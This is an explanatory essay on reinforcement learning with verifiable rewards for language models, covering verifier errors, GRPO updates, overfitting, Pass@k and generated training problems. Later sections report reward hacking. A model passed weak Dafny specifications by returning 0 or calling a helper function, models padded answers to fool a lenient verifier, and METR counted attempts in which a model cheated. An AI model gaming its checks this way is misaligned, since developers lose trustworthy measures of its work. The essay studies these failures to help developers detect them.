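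OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Problems with faulty tests are more likely to end up in such a group, so 59.4 per cent is not the error rate of the whole set. About 82 of them were flawed, which is a sixth of the full 500, and the other 362 may contain more. The figure also counts flawed problems rather than wrongly rejected answers, so it is not a false negative rate.

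Contamination can hide these flaws, because a model that has memorized the original repair can pass a test that rejects other correct repairs. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled release notes that mentioned a parameter the tests required.

### Checking the marks in a training run

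A developer can estimate both error rates by having an expert check some passed answers and some rejected ones. Suppose a verifier passes 600 of 1,000 answers, and the expert checks 100 from each group, finding that 10 of the passed answers are wrong and 20 of the rejected ones are right. Scaling up these results gives an estimate that the verifier passed 60 of 380 wrong answers and rejected 80 of 620 right ones.

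$$f_+ = \frac{60}{380} \approx 16\%, \qquad f_- = \frac{80}{620} \approx 13\%, \qquad J \approx 0.71$$

The false positive rate is 16 per cent, even though only 10 per cent of passes were wrong, because it is the share of all wrong answers that passed. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, since those answers change.

The developer should then sort the errors by problem. More answers per problem or a correction may be enough if the errors are scattered, but if they cluster on certain problems, the key or the tests for those problems probably need repair. Problems that the model always fails are a good place to start, because faulty tests are concentrated there. But the wrong keys in Zhu and Kang's experiments produced unusually high rewards, so the expert should also check some problems where the reward rises fastest.

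## Language models trained on fixed sets of checkable problems

A verifier with a correct answer key gives a language model much of the protection against overfitting that an exact score gives a chess program. The verifier marks nearly every answer correctly, and the model writes new answers each time it is given a problem. But a chess program competes from the same starting position it trained from, whereas a model trained on 7,500 maths problems is used to solve different ones. Training also usually repeats the whole set many times.

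RLVR therefore has the same kind of reward as chess, but it trains repeatedly on a fixed set of problems, like the agents that memorised ten mazes. Language models have so far overfitted more slowly than those agents, partly because they know a great deal before RLVR starts and partly because of how the update works.

### One update with a group of answers

Most of the studies here use GRPO, the group-based method from the experiments with noisy rewards, or a close relative of it. For each problem, the model writes a group of *N* answers, often 8 or 16, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Write *R*<sub>i</sub> for the reward of answer *i*, *R̄* for the group's average and σ<sub>R</sub> for its standard deviation. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the advantage of the answer as

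$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

with a tiny constant added to σ<sub>R</sub> to avoid dividing by zero. The update raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for an answer with a negative one. A larger advantage means a stronger push.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
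| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If the model solves the problem in all eight attempts, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the marks teach the model nothing. The same happens if all eight answers are wrong. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p*, the chance that a group gives any signal is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

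If a model has probability *p* of answering a problem correctly, the chance that eight independent answers include both correct and incorrect ones is 99 per cent at *p* = 0.5, 57 per cent at *p* = 0.9 and 8 per cent at *p* = 0.99.

This slows memorising. A supervised model that already predicts a training label correctly can keep lowering its error by raising that label's probability, but GRPO stops reinforcing answers to a problem once the model solves it every time. A mark also carries little information, because it shows only whether a whole answer is right or wrong, while a written solution gives a supervised model the correct token at every step. And GRPO can reinforce only answers the model itself generates.

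The model's answers get little reuse. In a typical set-up, the model writes 8 answers to each of 128 problems, uses the 1,024 answers for eight small updates and then discards them. Only the problems are used again later in training, so the model could memorise those.

### Training on one problem

In the most extreme case, the training set is a single problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one maths problem, copied 128 times to fill each batch, so that the model wrote 1,024 answers to it at every step. The scores below are percentages, and the single problem in the second row is from geometry.

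| Training problems | MATH-500 | Average of six maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209, including these two | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Another run used a problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. In both runs, training accuracy levelled off near 100 per cent before step 100, but test scores kept rising. The sail run gained 3.4 points on the six-test average between steps 100 and 1,540, and the geometry run gained 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

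Overfitting became visible only after about 1,400 steps in the sail run and 1,800 in the geometry run. By then the model had written more than 1.4 million answers to the same question. At step 1,860, its answer to the sail problem mixed the correct calculation with meaningless text in several languages. The answer still earned the full reward because the verifier checked only the final result. The same model still wrote readable solutions to test problems and scored 74 per cent on MATH-500.

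A model can keep learning from a problem it almost always solves because it still makes occasional mistakes. If 99.5 per cent of answers are right, about five of the 128 groups in each step still contain a mistake, and a lone mistake among eight answers gets an advantage of −2.65. Such mistakes keep occurring as long as the answers vary. Wang and colleagues used an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, and without it the model improved little after step 150. The bonus added 2.3 points to the average score, and sampling more randomly during training added another 0.8.

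Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement, with one problem or with 1,209, to the model learning to present its answers in the expected format, so these results do not show that one problem can teach a model mathematics. When they removed the reward and trained with the entropy bonus alone, the MATH-500 score rose from 36.0 to 63.4 per cent in 20 steps, nearly three quarters of the headline gain. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained much less, rising from 40.8 to 45.8 per cent with the sail problem and to 43.2 with the larger set. MATH-500 problems may also have appeared in Qwen's earlier training, and the scores come from the checkpoints that did best on the tests themselves.

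The reward still mattered, as was clearest when Wang and colleagues changed the answer key for the sail problem. The original key gave 12.8, but the accurate answer is 12.7.

| Answer in the key | Did the model learn to give it? | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 (original) | Yes | 74.8 |
| 12.7 (accurate) | Yes | 73.4 |
| 4 (wrong) | Yes | 57.0 |
| A large number the model never guessed | No | 64.4 |

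An answer key the model could never match gave no reward, so the result was about the same as training with the entropy bonus alone. Using the wrong answer 4 as the key gave a worse result, because the model could learn to produce it, but only by abandoning sound reasoning. Training with a correct or nearly correct key led to scores about 10 points higher than training with no reward.

The experiment is strong evidence that repeating a problem does not quickly destroy what a model has already learned. It is much weaker evidence about training sets that contain something new for the model to learn. We also cannot use it to measure a generalisation gap, because one fairly easy problem and 500 mixed ones are not samples from the same distribution.

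### Twenty passes over the same problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a better test for an ordinary training set in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH training set, with eight answers per problem, and used MATH-500 for validation. Scores on both the training and validation problems improved during the first five passes. After that, the training score rose from 68.7 to 77.1 per cent while the validation score stayed near 72 per cent.

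Training success therefore went from about 3 points below the validation score to about 5 points above it. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so the gap at any one time means little, but its growth shows that the later passes mostly improved performance on the training problems. This is overfitting in the sense used here, though it did little harm by this measure, because performance on new problems did not change.

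A different measure does show harm. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* answers to a problem is right:

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

On two harder tests, training from pass 5 to pass 20 raised the average Pass@1 from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent but lowered Pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. The model became slightly more reliable on a single attempt but no longer found some solutions that it used to find occasionally.

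An invented example with two problems shows how Pass@1 can rise while Pass@256 falls. Before further training, the model solves the first problem in 50 per cent of attempts and the second in 1 per cent. Afterwards, it solves the first in 90 per cent and the second in 0.1 per cent. The average Pass@1 rises from 26 to 45 per cent, and the average Pass@256 falls from 96 to 61 per cent.

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to continued training on problems the model can already solve. A problem that the model solves one time in eight already has a Pass@256 of almost exactly 1, so further training on it cannot improve that score meaningfully. Instead, the updates concentrate probability on the solutions the model already prefers. By the end of training, the share of problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight had grown from 16.0 to 64.3 per cent.

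The size of the group also affects which solutions survive. Suppose that a fraction τ of the model's answers use a rare but correct method. Plyusov and colleagues calculate the probability that a group gives a signal without containing that method:

$$(1-\tau)^N - (p-\tau)^N - (1-p)^N$$

If the model solves the problem half the time and uses the rare method in 2 per cent of its answers, the probability that an update reinforces familiar methods at the rare one's expense is 48 per cent for groups of 2, 84 per cent for groups of 8, 52 per cent for groups of 32 and 8 per cent for groups of 128. The probability is lower for small groups because they often give no signal, and for large groups because they usually include the rare method. The sizes in common use fall in between, where it is highest.

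Larger groups need more computation, so Plyusov and colleagues instead reduce the weight of problems that the model mostly solves. They multiply each advantage by (1 − *q*)<sup>γ</sup>, where *q* is the share of right answers in the group. With γ = 1, a group with seven right answers out of eight counts for an eighth as much as before. On Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight, a weight of this form raised the average Pass@256 on maths tests from 64.1 to 70.3 per cent.

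Chen and colleagues trained only on problems for which all eight of the model's answers were wrong. On difficult tests, this raised Pass@256 above the untrained model's level. The method needs an update that does not subtract the group's average reward, because otherwise eight wrong answers give no signal. They also found that ordinary training made some previously unsolvable problems solvable, but made a larger number of solvable problems unsolvable. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when a model has learned to solve new problems.

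The drop in Pass@256 matters when a program can check hundreds of attempts and keep one that works, as with formal proofs. For that use, the later passes made the model worse. The developer can ignore the drop if the model will get only one attempt at each question.

The number of passes over a data set before test scores stop improving varies. When Wang and colleagues trained their smaller model on the 7,500 problems of MATH, its best MATH-500 score came at step 1,160, after about 20 passes. Training on their set of 1,209 problems produced no significant improvement after step 1,000, or about 106 passes, and test scores began to fall while training accuracy was still rising. These peaks are noisy, but they suggest that counting passes is no substitute for measuring performance on held-out problems.

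### How convincing is a validation peak?

A run in program verification had a clearer peak. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that proves whether a program satisfies a specification, a formal statement of what it should do. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the verifier and 0.1 if it compiled without passing. Tan used 618 problems for training and 265 for validation.

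| Step | Passes over the training set | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.022 |
| 430 | 11.3 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| 500 | 13.2 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

Tan reads the last two rows as a sign of overfitting, since the training reward rose while the validation reward fell. But the fall of 0.042 is small given that each validation score, based on one answer to each of 265 problems, has a standard error of about 0.03. Tan also tested the model every five steps, so 0.581 is the highest of about a hundred scores and luck probably raised it.

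The final difference of 0.21 between training and validation reward is harder to dismiss. But if the training figure comes from a single batch, it covers only 16 problems and could easily be off by 0.1. Averaging both rewards over the last 50 steps would have given a more reliable estimate of the difference. The run is consistent with overfitting after a dozen passes over a small set, but it does not show that stopping at step 430 would have produced a better model.

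Other runs show hardly any gap. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama models on tasks with a strict output format, such as labelling the people and places in a text, and reports that training and test performance stayed close throughout. The reward came from a frozen copy of the model, which scored how probable each output was and how well it preserved the input, so the method is not RLVR. Its results also show that a small gap does not mean training helped. When the reward used only the probability part, the smallest model's score on a classification task fell from 0.384 to 0.288, even though its training and test performance stayed close.

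### Generating new problems

When repeated problems stop helping, a developer can write a program that produces new ones. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 such programs, called environments. Each can produce an unlimited number of problems of one type, such as lists to sort, sudoku puzzles or functions to integrate, and check the answers.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. A program can make an integration problem without integrating anything itself. It picks a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate. A sudoku checker needs only the rules, so it can accept any valid solution instead of comparing the answer with a single key.

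New problems do not help if they are too easy. A model that can already sort five numbers will sort any new list of five, so all its answers will be right and the group will give no training signal. Zeng and colleagues therefore adjust the difficulty during training. Each environment starts at its easiest level. When the model gets at least 90 per cent of answers right at the hardest level in use, the program adds a harder level, and it eventually drops the easiest.

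They compared this with environments whose range of difficulty stayed fixed. These also generated new problems throughout, so the model could not have memorised them. Training still stalled once the model had mastered an easy range, and it was inefficient when most problems in the range were too hard. If the training curve flattens on generated problems, the developer may therefore need harder problems rather than more of them.

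Zeng and colleagues then took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already trained on a large, fixed data set for more than 20,000 GPU hours, until it stopped improving. Further training on the same data raised its average score on six reasoning tests by 0.49 points, while training on the 400 environments raised it by 3.37 points with less than a third of the computation. They also tested another model of the same size that had not yet had reinforcement learning for reasoning. It scored about 2 points higher after training on the environments than after training on a data set of 103,000 maths problems.

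The comparison changes several things at once, because the generated problems were new, covered other kinds of task, and got harder as the model improved. Zeng and colleagues separately varied the number of environments and found that training on more of them consistently improved performance on held-out environments, so variety explains part of the gain. Isolating the effect of repetition would require generating one fixed set of problems from the same 400 programs, training on it many times, and comparing the result with a run that never repeats a problem.

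### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning also trains a language model on a fixed set of problems, but the model learns to copy written solutions. Chu and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt explained the change.

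With the new rule, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 11.5 to 15.0 per cent, while fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4. The difference was far larger in a navigation task where the model gave directions as compass points in training and as left or right turns in the test. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy per step from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, and fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3.

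The title goes further than these experiments can support. Both tests change the rules used in training, so they do not measure a generalisation gap. The model also needed some fine-tuning to produce answers in a usable form before reinforcement learning began, so the experiments compare further fine-tuning with a switch to reinforcement learning.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin et al., 2025) disputes this explanation. It argues that fine-tuning failed largely because every training prompt stated the same rule, so the model could learn to answer without using it. When the instructions varied during training, fine-tuned models followed new instructions well. Adding written reasoning to the training solutions also helped with harder problems, and the two changes together matched or beat reinforcement learning in the paper's tests. Varying the instructions is similar to moving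 the coin in a few levels of CoinRun, where the coin had always been in the same place and agents had learned to rely on that.

Learning from its own answers may still offer a model some protection, because GRPO works with wording the model already produces, whereas copying shifts the model's probabilities towards another author's wording, token by token. But the choice of method does not make up for a training set in which an important feature never varies.

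### When the verifier has a blind spot

In the cases so far, the verifier has graded answers correctly or made mistakes on at most a few problems. A verifier can also miss a whole type of error, and a model that finds this type of error can exploit it on every problem, including held-out ones.

This happened in Tan's Dafny run. One specification required only that the result be at least zero, so the model wrote a program that returned 0, and it passed. Another included a helper function that calculated the required answer, and the model's program called it. The verifier was right to accept both programs because they satisfied their specifications, but those specifications did not describe the intended task. The validation problems had the same weaknesses, so the rise from 0.022 to 0.581 partly measures skill at finding them. Tan inspected only five validation problems at each checkpoint,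 which is enough to show that the fault occurred but not how often.

Tan then had another language model rate each task for difficulty and for how well its specification matched the description. Only 1,149 of 2,334 tasks met the standard. On the filtered tasks, a new run that let the model see the verifier's messages and try again raised the pass rate from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent. That is lower than 58.1 per cent, but it is better evidence that the model had learned to write verified programs.

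Researchers need to know the true reward of every answer to measure how far such a fault misleads a developer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against several faulty verifiers. They used security gateways like the one in their experiment with a small language model and an exact verifier, and the model again had to name the features of a request that explained the gateway's decision. An exact program also scored every answer, but its scores did not affect training.

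One verifier checked only whether the named features were sufficient to force the decision. It ignored unnecessary ones. Suppose that three features decide a case and the model lists eight, including those three. The verifier gives full marks. The true reward combines recall, the share of the needed features that the answer names, with precision, the share of the named features that matter. Here recall is 1 and precision is 3/8, so the combined score is

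$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.375}{1 + 0.375} \approx 0.55$$

The model learned to pad its answers. In the two runs with this verifier, the average number of features it named rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. On 96 held-out cases from gateways the model had never trained on, the verifier's average score at the end of the first run was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The reward gap was therefore 0.273.

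The table compares several verifiers. All runs started from a true reward of 0.731. Where two figures are given, they come from two runs.

| What the verifier did | True reward after training | Steps without any signal, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Scored answers exactly | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Used a gateway with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Used a language model to read the answers | 0.865 | 26 |
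| Checked only the words "allow" or "block" | 0.714 | 137 |
| Ignored unnecessary features | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Misread each feature with probability 0.3 | 0.641 | 0 |

The verifier that checked only the decision gave almost every answer full marks from the start, so nearly every group of answers gave no training signal. A developer would have seen a perfect training reward while the model hardly learned. The verifier with a missing rule scored answers far too low on average, yet training against it worked about as well as training with the exact reward. GRPO-style updates subtract the group's average reward, so a verifier can be too strict or too generous without doing harm as long as it ranks the answers correctly.

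Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend testing a verifier's rankings before training begins. They wrote sample answers that they knew to be precise, incomplete, padded or wrong, and counted how often each verifier ranked the worse of two answers higher. The verifier that ignored unnecessary features made this mistake 20.8 per cent of the time. The one that checked only the decision made it 50.4 per cent of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. A developer without an exact program could ask an expert to rank the sample answers.

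The size of the damage is much less certain than its direction. In the original experiment, models trained with the padding-blind verifier ended about 0.22 below those trained with the exact reward. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the comparison in ten runs with other software, models and settings. The padding-blind models ended lower every time, and by more than two standard errors in seven runs, but the difference was only 0.017 to 0.096. They tested several explanations for the smaller effect, such as numerical precision and the number of trained weights, but none accounted for it.

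Blind spots also distort tests of finished models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It then estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not regard either figure as robust. A developer whose model may have learned to exploit its verifier should likewise report the score both with and without the attempts in which it cheated.
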